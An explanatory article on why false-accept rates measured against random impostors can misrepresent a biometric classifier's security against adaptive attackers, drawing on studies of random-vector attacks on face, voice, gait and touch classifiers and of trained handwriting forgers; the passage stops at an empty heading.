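# Why Tests Against Random Impostors Can Mislead About a Classifier's Security Against Adaptive Attackers

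## What error rates measure and who the attacker is assumed to be

A security classifier is a program that accepts or rejects each incoming attempt. Examples include face unlock on phones, spam filters, malware detectors and the filters that screen requests to language models. Buyers and researchers usually compare such programs by their error rates. In biometrics, the automated recognition of people by traits such as face, fingerprint, voice or gait, the rate of wrong acceptances normally comes from a test in which nobody tries to deceive the system.

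An attacker who tries to fool the classifier may succeed far more often than a random impostor. The design that wrongly accepts the fewest random impostors may also be easier to attack than another design. Showing this second problem takes more work, since a tester has to measure at least two designs against both random impostors and adaptive attackers.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In verification, a person claims an identity and a system checks the claim. At enrolment the system stores a template, a record of measurements of a trait such as a fingerprint. At each later attempt a sensor captures a fresh sample, software takes the same measurements from it, and a matcher scores how closely they agree with the template. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold. Two captures of one finger never agree exactly, because angle and moisture change, so some genuine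 attempts score low. Some strangers' fingers score high by chance.

The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor attempts that it accepts. Both are measured at a single threshold. *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules for certifying login devices from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, defines FAR as accepted impostor transactions divided by all impostor transactions, and requires FAR and FRR to be measured at the same fixed threshold.

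Suppose a tester collects ten genuine and twenty impostor attempts, each scored from 0 to 100. The genuine scores are 52, 61, 68, 74, 79, 83, 86, 90, 93 and 97. Fourteen impostor scores are below 50, and the other six are 50, 53, 56, 59, 64 and 71.

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | FAR | Genuine users rejected | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 60 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
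| 70 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 75 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Raising the threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. At a threshold of 60, both rates are 10%, which is this system's equal error rate (EER). A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off with one point per threshold, plotting FAR on the horizontal axis and the share of genuine attempts accepted on the vertical axis. This system's curve passes through (30%, 100%), (10%, 90%) and (5%, 70%). Many biometric testers prefer a detection error trade-off plot, which has an error rate on each axis and often uses a logarithmic scale so that the curves of good systems are not bunched in one corner. Any system can reach a FAR of zero by rejecting everybody, so two systems' FARs can be compared meaningfully only at equal FRR.

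Papers also call FAR the false positive rate or the false match rate. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) uses false match rate for single comparisons and FAR for whole transactions, which may allow several tries. With three independent tries, a false match rate of 1% gives a FAR of nearly 3%.

Suppose somebody holds a photograph of the user up to the camera, and the photograph scores 80. The system accepts it at every threshold in the table, including the one where FAR is zero. The thirty test scores did not reveal this because none of them came from a photograph.

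### The impostors in an ordinary test

For Mansfield and Wayman, an impostor attempt is a "zero-effort" attempt, in which a person presents their own trait as if checking it against their own template. In a signature verification test, for example, the impostor signs their own name. Mansfield and Wayman wrote that testers may need a second measure, based on "active impostor attempts", where a trait is easy to imitate, but they left the methods and level of skill for such attempts outside the scope of their guide.

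In many tests, nobody claims a false identity. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, a laboratory records people as they verify themselves and stores the samples. It later calculates the FAR by using software to compare each person's samples with other people's templates, so the "impostor" samples all come from honest users.

Standards bodies acknowledge this limitation. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the current international standard, excludes from its scope the error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert the system. A note in the FIDO Alliance rules warns that FAR gives no information about behaviour under a dedicated attack. The US standards agency NIST makes the same point about the false match rate in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), and gives it as one reason for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator. FIDO and NIST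 both set a separate limit for fakes. At FIDO's highest level, a device must keep FAR below 0.01% but may accept up to 7% of the fakes of each tested type.

### Attacks and attackers

In a zero-effort attack, an impostor presents their own ordinary sample under another person's identity, without trying to imitate or deceive. In a fixed attack, the attacker tries to deceive the classifier but doesn't tailor the attack to it. For example, someone might print a photograph of the victim and show it to the camera at a door. This is also a presentation attack, or spoofing, which means showing a sensor a fake or altered trait. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the classifier or its responses. The person with the photograph would be making an adaptive attack if they tried several photographs and then modified whichever one came closest to being accepted.

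For either kind of deliberate attack, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that the classifier wrongly accepts, measured for a named attack with stated limits on tries, time and money. This rate is hard to interpret without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg (2020), in *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication*, sort attackers differently, into four classes based on capability and effort. Capability ranges from an average user with no special knowledge (C1), through a developer who knows the internal structure but holds no secret keys (C2), to a manufacturer, owner or operator with access to keys or hardware (C3). Effort ranges from the resources of an individual (E1), through those of an organisation (E2), to those of a state (E3).

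| Class | Capability and effort | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effort | C1, E1 | A curious colleague, or a stranger who finds a phone |
| Minimal effort | C1, E1–E2 | A student or colleague of the researchers who imitates a chosen victim without special skill |
| Advanced effort | C1–C2, E1–E3, but never C2 with E3 | A professional actor with training in copying body movements |
| Guaranteed success | C2–C3, E1–E3 | Anyone with the means to break the method, such as an insider who holds the keys |

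The guaranteed success class is defined by its outcome. Mayrhofer and colleagues assume that a sufficiently capable attacker can break any method, and they use this class to ask designers to state the weakest attacker who would break theirs. The classes do not correspond to the distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks. For example, the advanced class may include both an actor who rehearses a victim's walk from video, which is a fixed attack, and one who rehearses while watching the matcher's score, which is an adaptive attack.

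The paper then applies the scheme to the literature on mobile device authentication, which includes graphical passwords and device pairing as well as biometrics. More than half of the work it considers falls into the zero-effort or minimal-effort class. The paper attributes this partly to researchers concentrating on usability and leaving security for later. One system for recognising speakers during phone calls reached over 95% accuracy with 17 people, but its designers considered no attacker at all, although a simple voice replay might have fooled it. A system of passwords drawn with the eyes resisted people looking over the user's shoulder but was defeated by attackers with video recordings.

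These classes reflect the strength of the tests that researchers ran. A method in the zero-effort class may be robust, but researchers had not tested whether it was. The survey is also several years old and covers one field.

Practice since then has been mixed. *NeuroIDBench* (2024), a benchmark for authentication by brainwaves, still takes the zero-effort attacker as its primary threat, but it separates attackers whose data was used in training from those whose data was not, and its authors expect the second group to be more dangerous. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) defends zero-effort testing on the grounds that nobody can imitate brain signals because nobody can observe them from outside, and that the study's question was how reliably the method works from one session to the next. FAR is a sensible measure for that question, but the security argument covers only imitation,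 not stolen recordings or program-generated inputs. *BioMoTouch* (2026), a touch authentication system, uses a harsher threat model that includes people who mimic the victim's touch, artificial copies of the finger and "puppet" attacks that exploit the victim's real finger.

### Why a low FAR leaves the question open

The relation between FAR and security can be put exactly. For a user *u*, let the acceptance region *R(u)* be the set of all inputs that the classifier would accept as *u*, whether or not a real sample ever falls there. Let *P* be the distribution of samples that ordinary people produce when they use the system normally. Then

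FAR = Pr[ *x* lies in *R(u)* ], with *x* drawn from *P* and *u* a random other user.

An attack *a* is any procedure that produces an input *a(u)* aimed at user *u*. Its success rate is *S(a)* = Pr[ *a(u)* lies in *R(u)* ]. The threat model fixes a set *T* of attacks that the attacker is able to carry out, and an attacker with a free choice will take the best of them. The quantity that matters for security is therefore

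*S\** = the largest value of *S(a)* over all attacks *a* in *T* (strictly, the supremum).

If *T* includes presenting one's own sample to a random user's account, then one attack in *T* has a success rate equal to FAR. This shows only that *S\** ≥ FAR, so *S\** could be anywhere from FAR to 100%.

This gap remains even when the ordinary error rates are zero. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) prove that a classifier can make no false accepts or false rejects on its data and still have an acceptance region of positive volume. If every measured feature runs from 0 to 1, that volume equals the probability that the classifier accepts a uniformly random input. Testing on samples from *P* does not estimate this probability, because *P* may put almost no weight on that region.

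FAR is only a lower bound on *S\**, so comparing two designs' FARs does not show which is more secure. Suppose design A has a FAR of 0.1% and design B a FAR of 1%. Then *S\** lies between 0.1% and 100% for A and between 1% and 100% for B, so either design could have the higher *S\**. A FAR of 20% is enough to show that a lock is insecure, but a FAR of 0.01% is not enough to show that it is secure. To prove that A is safer, an evaluator would need an upper bound on *S\** for A that is below the lower bound for B.

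Testing against a real attack helps, but the risk measured against one particular adversary is only a lower bound on the worst case. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes this argument about classifiers in general and calls the difference between the two the model's "obscurity to the adversary". A good score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. The same is true of a biometric test that uses printed photographs when the attacker could also make a mask.

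The proviso about *T* matters because a program that sends numbers straight to a matcher has no face or finger of its own to present, so FAR may not be a lower bound on its success rate. Zhao and colleagues sent random inputs to sixteen combinations of classifier and trait, with each classifier set to its equal error rate (EER). Average acceptance exceeded the EER in nine combinations. In the other seven, random inputs did no better than ordinary impostors.

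### Three ways to go wrong

An evaluator who reads the false acceptance rate (FAR) as an attacker's chance of success may underestimate the risk. In *Measuring and mitigating targeted biometric impersonation* (2014), Bustard, Carter and colleagues tested a face verification algorithm on images of 1,009 people, at the threshold where its false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 17%. When each attacker claimed the identity of the enrolled person whom the algorithm rated most similar, the acceptance rate rose to 51%, even though no attacker used a disguise or fake. They acknowledge that the algorithm was well behind the commercial products of its day, so the threefold rise is better evidence about FAR as a measure than about the security of any product. For gait, *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (2023) reports that 80% of the user models based on accelerometer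 data accepted more than half of the attempts in a prepared attack.

Ranking designs wrongly is a separate error from understating their risk, and it takes more evidence to establish. If every design accepted attackers at exactly three times its FAR, FAR would understate the risk of each design but still rank them correctly. A rank reversal occurs when design A beats design B on zero-effort error but loses to it under a stated attack. Bustard and colleagues found something short of a reversal: two versions of a system that tied on zero-effort error but differed under attack. They rescaled the match scores separately for each enrolled person, to even out the differences between people who are easy and hard to confuse with others. The change had no significant effect on zero-effort performance, but it cut the acceptance of targeted attackers from 51% to 42%. An engineer relying on the zero-effort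 test would see no reason to prefer the safer version.

An average FAR can also hide weak accounts. An average of 1% over a hundred users may mean that every account admits one stranger in a hundred, or that 98 accounts admit no strangers and two admit half of them. An attacker who can identify those two accounts faces a FAR of 50%. In *Biometric System Security*, Adler describes a classification by Doddington and colleagues: "sheep" are users for whom a system works well, "goats" are hard to recognise, "lambs" are easy to imitate and "wolves" easily pass for others. Lambs and wolves account for much of the FAR, and Adler points out that attackers could target lambs and recruit wolves.

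The weakness may also lie in particular pairs of people. Bustard and colleagues imagine a population made up entirely of identical twins. Each person resembles one other and differs from everyone else, so random pairings give a low FAR, but an attacker who targets their own twin would very often succeed. In their guide, Mansfield and Wayman tell testers to leave genetically identical pairs out of the false match rate because their scores follow a different distribution. That is reasonable for predicting everyday performance, but it removes the cases that such an attacker would choose.

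### A worked reversal

Which of two systems ranks as more secure can depend on the kind of attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that both reject 5% of genuine attempts. System A has a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1% against random impostors and accepts 60% of fakes. System B has a FAR of 1% and accepts 10% of fakes. On FAR alone, A looks ten times better, even though it accepts six times as many fakes.

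Let *p* be the share of impostor attempts that use fakes, and let the rest be zero-effort. System A then accepts a share 0.001(1 − *p*) + 0.60*p* of all impostor attempts, and system B accepts 0.01(1 − *p*) + 0.10*p*. These shares are equal when 0.009(1 − *p*) = 0.50*p*, which gives *p* = 0.009/0.509, or about 1.8%.

| Fakes among 10,000 impostor attempts | Accepted by A | Accepted by B |
|---|---|---|
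| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 (1%) | 70 | 109 |
| 180 (1.8%) | 118 | 116 |
| 500 (5%) | 310 | 145 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 609 | 190 |

System A's FAR is much lower in relative terms, but in absolute terms it rejects only nine more ordinary impostors per thousand. It also accepts 500 more fakes per thousand, so even a small proportion of fakes among the impostors is enough to outweigh that advantage.

The totals count every wrong acceptance as equally bad, which favors system A. At a 1% share of fakes, A wrongly admits 70 people and B admits 109, but 60 of those admitted by A are deliberate attackers, compared with 10 for B. An owner who worries mainly about theft might choose B even when the share of fakes is well below the crossover.

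Attackers choose *p*, so it can change. If they learn that fakes get past system A more than half the time, they will stop trying their own faces, and *p* will rise towards 100%. At that point, system A will admit six in ten impostor attempts, compared with one in ten for system B.

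## Random inputs to face, voice, gait and touch classifiers

Zhao and colleagues measured a reversal in real classifiers like the one in the worked example, whose two systems were invented. Their attack takes almost no skill. The attacker bypasses the camera or microphone and sends the classifier a list of random numbers in place of the measurements that software would normally take from a face, voice, walk or swipe. Of the four face classifiers tested, the one with the fewest ordinary errors accepted 78% of these lists.

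The attacker knows how many numbers to send and what range they should fall in but does not tailor them to the classifier, so this is a fixed attack. An adaptive attacker could start the same way and then improve, so the acceptance rates below are minimums for anyone with the same access.

### Why a classifier accepts inputs that resemble nobody

A classifier receives a list of measurements called a feature vector. If the vector has *n* features, each between 0 and 1, every possible vector is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The vectors that the classifier accepts as user *u* form the acceptance region *R(u)*, and the volume of this region is the chance that the classifier accepts a uniformly random vector as *u*.

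The false accept rate (FAR) depends only on where ordinary people's samples fall, so the two numbers can differ greatly when those samples occupy a small part of the cube.

Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single feature, where all the target user's samples fall below 0.5 and everybody else's fall above it. A classifier that draws its boundary at 0.5 makes no errors, so its FAR and false reject rate (FRR) are both zero. But a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.5 half the time, so an attacker who submits random numbers needs two tries on average. Zhao and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any number of features. If the first feature alone separates the user from everybody else, a classifier can ignore the rest and accept half the feature space without making an error on its data.

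With many features, real samples fill very little of the cube. If a user's samples cover at most half the range of each of n features, they fill at most 1/2ⁿ of the cube, or less than a millionth for 20 features. For face data with 512 features, Zhao and colleagues estimated that an average user's samples covered about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the cube, and a sample of other people's data about 10⁻⁵⁵. These figures are tiny mostly because there are so many features. Even a box that covers 65% of every range would have a volume of only about 10⁻⁹⁶. Still, a random vector will almost never land among anybody's real samples, so a classifier that accepted only inputs close to the user's own samples would reject practically all random vectors.

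Training does not require a classifier to be that strict. The training algorithm moves the boundary to reduce mistakes on labelled examples, so regions without examples can fall on either side of it without penalty. For one face feature, Zhao and colleagues divided the range into 100 bins. The target user's samples fell in 35 bins and those of ten other people fell in 50, with some overlap, while 24 bins were empty.

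The size of the acceptance region also depends on how much the samples vary. In a simulation with 50 artificial users and 50 features, Zhao and colleagues made only one user's samples more variable. That user's FAR and FRR rose slightly, but the acceptance region grew to cover nearly the whole cube. This happened with all four types of classifier, and the averages over all users barely changed. When they made the other users' samples more variable instead, the first user's acceptance region shrank because the classifier had learned to reject a wider variety of inputs.

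### Sixteen combinations of trait and classifier

For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues used real data on four traits.

| Trait | People | Features | What the features describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 30 | 562 | Motion recorded by a phone worn at the waist |
| Touch | 35 | 27 | Swipes on a phone screen |
| Face | 100 | 512 | Photographs, as summarised by a neural network |
| Voice | 118 | 1,024 | Recorded speech, as summarised by a neural network |

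They trained four types of classifier on each trait: a linear support vector machine (SVM), a radial SVM, a random forest and a deep neural network. An SVM places a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary is flat in a linear SVM and can be curved in a radial one. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each person and each type of classifier. They trained each model on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, with roughly equal numbers of genuine and impostor samples. They then sent one million random vectors to each model and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. The figures below are for the equal error rate (EER) threshold.

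The impostors in the test had also supplied training examples, so the classifiers had already learned to reject those people. This tends to lower the EER. Zhao and colleagues expected the classifiers to accept fewer random vectors as well, because the impostors' examples add variety to what a classifier learns to reject.

### The reversal among face classifiers

The face results include a second attack, in which the attacker submits images made of random pixels and the system extracts the features itself.

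| Face classifier | EER | Random vectors accepted | Random images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3% | 78% | 2% |
| Radial SVM | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Linear SVM | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |

The random forest has the lowest EER but is by far the worst at rejecting random vectors. An attacker submitting them would need fewer than two tries on average to be accepted. The neural network has about three times the random forest's EER but accepts about an eighth as many random vectors.

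The EERs are approximate because Zhao and colleagues tried only 100 thresholds, so the one-point gap between the random forest and the radial SVM could be too small to matter. Even if the two were tied, an engineer couldn't tell from their EERs that one accepts 1% of random vectors and the other 78%. The reversal between the random forest and the neural network involves a larger gap in EER.

Zhao and colleagues show in their conference slides that a stricter threshold can reduce the random forest's acceptance of random vectors to zero, but it also rejects more genuine users. They suggest that this works because each tree learns from a different subset of the data, so the trees' votes differ in regions with no training data and few random vectors receive a large majority. For the linear SVM, acceptance of random vectors stayed nearly flat as the threshold changed. A stricter threshold there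 would reject more genuine users and still accept most of the random vectors that the system had accepted before.

The random forest is again the best of the four classifiers when the inputs are random images. Zhao and colleagues tested this by generating 100,000 images of random pixels and passing them through the same neural network that extracts features from photographs. The resulting vectors occupied only about 5 × 10⁻³⁹⁰ of the cube, so a classifier's treatment of random images depends on how it labels that tiny region. The radial SVM accepts 1% of the cube as a whole but 9% of the vectors from that region.

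The safest choice therefore depends on what an attacker can submit. In this test, the random forest does best against attackers who can submit only images, and the radial SVM does best against those who can submit feature vectors. If attackers can choose between the two, what matters is each classifier's worse result. By that measure the radial SVM is best with 9%, just ahead of the neural network with 10%.

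### Where the order held

For the other three traits, the classifier with the lowest EER also accepted the smallest share of random vectors. Each cell below gives the EER followed by that share.

| Trait | Random forest | Radial SVM | Linear SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 9%, 3% | 14%, 18% | 16%, 24% | 21.5%, 20% |
| Touch | 21%, 23% | 26.5%, 41% | 32.5%, 49% | 32.5%, 30% |
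| Voice | 4%, 1% | 2%, 0% | 3%, 8% | 11.5%, 8% |

An engineer who chose by EER would have picked the random forest for gait and touch and the radial SVM for voice, and tests with random vectors would have given no reason to change those choices. For touch, the random forest also did best when the attacker submitted artificial swipes instead of feature vectors. It accepted 18% of them, while the other three classifiers accepted between 32% and 45%.

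Some reversals appear lower in the rankings. For gait, the linear SVM has a lower EER than the neural network but accepts more random vectors. The same is true of the radial SVM compared with the neural network for touch, and of the linear SVM compared with the random forest for voice. Of the 24 pairs of classifiers within the four traits, seven change order, including four pairs of face classifiers.

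These reversals are separate from the finding that classifiers accepted random vectors at a rate above the EER in nine of the sixteen combinations. For example, the touch random forest is one of the nine, but it is the best touch classifier on both measures.

### Averages hide exposed accounts

The voice random forest accepted only 1% of random vectors on average. But one user's model accepted nearly all of them, and two others accepted about 50% and 30%. These three of the 118 users are enough to account for the whole average. The first had an EER of about 10% and the other two had EERs well below that, so the problem was hard to see from their EERs.

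Zhao and colleagues also found that some gait models with a false acceptance rate of around 20% accepted almost every random vector. More than half of the users had touch models that accepted random vectors more often than they accepted ordinary impostors.

### Matchers that measure distance

Earlier work was more reassuring about random guessing. According to Zhao and colleagues, *On the Leakage of Information in Biometric Authentication* (Pagnin, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2014) found that a random guess's chance of success falls exponentially as the number of features grows. That analysis assumed a matcher that accepts an input only if it is close enough to the stored template.

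*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) describes the acceptance region of this kind of matcher as a sphere or a cone centred on the template, depending on how the system measures closeness. With many features, this region takes up very little of the space, and the matcher has no large empty areas to assign to acceptance or rejection.

Zhao and colleagues compared three learned classifiers with a matcher based on cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. The matcher accepted almost no random vectors but had a higher EER than the learned classifiers, so the two measures again ranked them in opposite orders. The comparison used simulated users, and Zhao and colleagues left further study of such matchers to later work.

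A small acceptance region protects only against blind guessing. Rahimi and colleagues showed that an adaptive attacker who can submit vectors repeatedly may reconstruct the template from the system's accept and reject decisions alone. The attack relies partly on the region's simple shape, the same property that defeats random vectors.

*Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) still treats the false match rate as the probability that a random biometric input will match a stored template. This is sound when the input is a real sample from a random person, but not when a learned classifier receives numbers that didn't come from a person.

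### Training on noise

Classifiers accept inputs from empty regions of the feature space because they have no training examples there. Zhao and colleagues therefore added artificial vectors to the training data and labelled them as impostors. The training set was then one third genuine samples, one third samples from other people and one third noise.

They chose noise that would usually fall far from the user's own values. For each feature where the user's mean *μ* was 0.5 or less, they drew noise from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with parameters *α* = |0.5 − *μ*| + 0.5 and *β* = 0.5. If *μ* was above 0.5, they swapped the two parameters. The noise is therefore concentrated near 1 when the user's mean is near 0, and near 0 when the mean is near 1. When the mean is 0.5, it is concentrated near both ends.

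| Face classifier | EER before and after | Random vectors accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3%, 3% | 78%, 0% |
| Radial SVM | 4%, 4% | 1%, 1% |
| Linear SVM | 5%, 6.5% | 15%, 11% |
| Neural network | 9.5%, 6.5% | 10%, 4% |

The random forest now performs best on both measures. Its earlier weakness therefore came from its training data and is not a fixed property of random forests. The repair did not noticeably change the EER, so an evaluator looking only at ordinary errors could not have told the vulnerable version from the repaired one.

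The EER stayed the same or improved in thirteen of the sixteen combinations. According to the paper's table of results, the acceptance rate for random vectors still exceeded the EER in two combinations, the linear SVMs for face and voice. The paper's text gives the number as one in one place and zero in another. Two users of the voice random forest also remained exposed.

Training on noise helped much less against random images. The radial SVM for faces still accepted 9% of them, and the linear SVM's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 14%. The noise vectors were unlikely to land in the tiny region that random images occupy, so training on them did not teach the classifiers to reject that region. Zhao and colleagues then added vectors from random images or artificial swipes to the training data, and acceptance of such inputs fell to 3% or less for every face and touch classifier.

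They suggest that once training on noise has brought the acceptance rate for random vectors below the FAR, an evaluator can safely use the FAR as the baseline chance of finding an input close to the template. Their image results give reason to doubt this. After training on noise, the radial SVM for faces accepted 1% of random vectors, well below its EER of 4%, but it still accepted 9% of random images. Each repair worked on the kind of input it was designed for, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the noise and searched for inputs the classifier still accepted.

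### Can an attacker reach the classifier?

The attack requires a way around the sensor, because people who unlock phones or enter buildings present a face to a camera and cannot submit a list of 512 numbers. The attacker also needs the username, the number of features and their ranges.

Zhao and colleagues argue that some systems may well offer such a route. A cloud service might extract features on the user's device and send only those, because they take less space than an image and reveal less about the user. 512 features can fit in 512 bytes, while even a 60-by-60-pixel colour image takes about 10.8 kilobytes uncompressed. A badly configured service could leave this interface open. Earlier researchers had also shown that a compromised replacement part in a phone can inject false touches. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how commercial systems are built, and they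 did not attack one.

Rahimi and colleagues say that work on protecting templates commonly assumes an attacker can submit arbitrary feature vectors. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft of a standard, addresses attackers who feed data into a biometric system without using its sensor. Neither source shows how many deployed systems let anyone submit feature vectors directly.

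Garcia, Choi and colleagues point out in *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication* (2018) that real authentication systems usually return only a yes or a no and restrict the number of attempts. Hiding other output offers little protection against a random-vector attack, which needs only the yes or no. Restricting attempts helps when acceptance is low. If a model accepts 1% of random vectors, five tries give the attacker just under a 5% chance of getting in. If it accepts 78%, the first try will probably succeed.

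Random vectors do not always get past a classifier. Garcia and colleagues tried them on a face system and, according to Zhao and colleagues, broke into only one of 16 accounts. Garcia's team drew the vectors' values from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

The objection is stronger against the random images. A face recognition system normally finds the face in a picture and crops to it before extracting features. Zhao and colleagues skipped this step because random pixels contain no face. A system that refused any picture without a face would presumably stop these images before they reached the classifier. Checks for a live person would add another barrier, and Zhao and colleagues say that their attack applies only after an attacker gets past such defences.

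The 78% figure is therefore a weak reason to reject the random forest for a door that takes input only from a camera. If a service accepts feature vectors over a network, the figure is a decisive reason to reject the model unless the operator retrains it or closes the interface.

### Replications in gait and touch

*iCTGAN* (Mo and Kumar, 2022) repeated the gait experiment with the same four types of classifier on three datasets, including one that Zhao and colleagues had used.

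| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training on beta noise | Training on generated impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original phone data | 12% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Second phone dataset | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Smartwatch data | 7.75% | 3.75% | 2.5% |

The figures are the average percentages of random vectors that the classifiers accepted. On the original data, the average of 12% is somewhat below the 16% or so that Zhao and colleagues found, and the averages on the two new datasets were lower still. Individual classifiers accepted between 0% and 24%. The weakness therefore recurs, but its size depends heavily on the data. The last column shows the results with Mo and Kumar's own defence, in which a neural network generates extra impostor samples that resemble real ones. They tested both defences against random vectors only.

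*GANTouch* (Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) trained touch models for 117 people and sent each model 10,000 random vectors. Depending on the classifier, the models accepted 7–12% of ordinary impostors and 9–27% of random vectors. Like the face random forest, models based on XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, did very well against ordinary impostors but poorly against random vectors.

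Agrawal and colleagues also tested the models on impostors from three other datasets, none of whom was trying to deceive the models. The models accepted these impostors considerably more often than impostors from the dataset used in training. A low FAR may therefore partly reflect how closely the test impostors resemble the people the classifier learned to reject.

Neither replication covers faces, where Zhao and colleagues found the largest reversal. Random vectors are also a crude input. When Agrawal and colleagues instead generated vectors from the mean and spread of each feature in other swipe datasets, the touch models accepted 24–34% of them, depending on the classifier.

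## Trained and computer-generated handwriting forgeries

A handwriting forger can use the same pen and tablet as the victim, whereas random vectors are useful only to an attacker who can get around the sensor. *Biometric Authentication Revisited* (Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti, 2006) tested one handwriting system against several kinds of forger. The equal error rate (EER) was 5.5% when other people wrote the victim's passphrase in their ordinary handwriting, and 20.6% when talented forgers imitated the victim's handwriting after less than two hours of training and practice.

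### How the system checks a passphrase

Fifty people produced 11,038 handwriting samples on pen tablets over two months. Each wrote five two-word phrases, such as "crisis management", ten times, and ten more times about two weeks later. Ballard and colleagues avoided signatures partly for privacy and partly because a person has only one signature and can't easily replace it once someone learns to copy it.

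The tablet records where the pen is at each moment and whether it is touching the surface. From this the software computes 36 features, of which 15 are spatial, such as the width of the writing, and 21 are temporal, such as the total writing time. At enrolment the system finds the lowest and highest value of each feature in the owner's samples and widens that range a little at both ends. If the owner took between 4,000 and 5,000 milliseconds to write and the tolerance was 10%, the system would allow roughly 3,900 to 5,100.

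Each feature of a new sample that falls outside its range counts as one error. The system accepts the sample if the number of errors does not exceed a set limit. This limit serves as a threshold, except that raising it makes the system more lenient.

Ballard and colleagues calculated error rates after excluding erratic samples and the 8.7% of users whose writing was too inconsistent to enrol. This left 79% of the data, so the results probably understate how often the system would reject legitimate users in general use.

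### Five kinds of forgery

| Forgery | How it was made | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Another participant's ordinary writing of the same phrase | 5.5% |
| Static | A participant's copy, made after seeing an image of the victim's writing | 6.0% |
| Dynamic | A participant's copy, made after watching the writing replayed in real time | 7.9% |
| Trained | A copy by one of nine selected and trained forgers | 20.6% |
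| Generated | A program's assembly of fragments from the victim's other writing | 27.4% |

For each EER, only that row's forgeries count as impostor attempts. Naive forgeries are zero-effort attacks, although the impostor writes the victim's phrase. The others are mostly fixed attacks, since neither the forgers nor the program received the system's responses while preparing a forgery. The trained attack is partly adaptive, because Ballard and colleagues used the system's results to choose both the forgers and many of their victims.

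They write that testing with naive forgeries would overestimate the system's security by "nearly 375%". That figure is the ratio of 20.6 to 5.5, which is about 3.75, so the increase is about 275%.

Comparing EERs also understates the danger trained forgers would pose in practice, because each EER is measured at a different error limit. For trained forgeries, the limit is four errors, at which the system rejects 20.6% of the owners' own attempts. An operator who had tested only with dynamic forgeries would probably allow seven errors, at which the system rejects 7.9%. Trained forgeries must succeed at least as often at this looser limit as at four errors.

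In Ballard and colleagues' study, nine forgers did much better after training. When the system tolerated seven errors, acceptance rates rose by 47 percentage points for those copying mixed writing, which joins some letters and separates others. The rise was 34 points for block writing and 18 for cursive. The system therefore accepted at least 47% of the trained forgers' attempts at mixed writing.

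Ballard and colleagues advise against comparing forgers at an old limit in this way, because the trained group knew more and concentrated on styles that suited them. But an operator has to set the limit before knowing who will attack, so the acceptance rate at that limit is what matters in use.

### Talent, training and easier victims

Ballard and colleagues chose nine forgers, three for each style of writing, from people whose earlier forgeries were better than average, though they left out some of the best. They told the forgers what handwriting systems usually measure and asked each one to copy 15 samples in the style that forger was naturally good at. Sixty per cent of the samples came from the ten writers who were easiest to forge, and the rest from writers chosen at random.

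The forgers could replay the original, save their attempts and compare them with it. *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics* (Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose, 2006) reports that one forger wrote a single passphrase 106 times before being satisfied, and another replayed an original 40 times.

The easier victims do not seem to explain the high error rate. When Ballard and colleagues adjusted the results so that both rounds had the same mix of easy targets, the EER fell only from 20.6% to 20.0%, which was not a statistically significant change.

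The forgers improved between rounds, even though people chosen for unusually good results tend to do slightly worse the next time because some of them were lucky. Selection therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But no comparable group repeated the task without instruction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of practice and extra effort.

### When ordinary writing beats deliberate forgery

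Ballard and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the naive test, comparing each victim only with people who wrote in a similar style. At some error limits, the system accepted these "naive*" forgeries more often than static or dynamic ones, even though the naive* writers weren't trying to copy the victim.

The likely reason is that people write unnaturally when they concentrate on copying. A forger who follows the shape of each letter may slow down and hesitate, while somebody with similar handwriting writes with a natural rhythm. The features that forgers found hardest to reproduce fit this explanation, as they include the total writing time and the number of times the pen stops moving horizontally or vertically.

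A test against deliberate forgery can therefore understate the risk if the forgers are unskilled. Many forgers in the static test were bad at imitating handwriting, and their effort may even have made their writing less convincing. An evaluator who compared the naive EER of 5.5% with the static EER of 6.0% might wrongly conclude that forgery adds almost nothing to the risk. Research papers often call even poor attempts like these "skilled forgeries", meaning only that the forger had seen the victim's writing.

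### Forgeries assembled by a program

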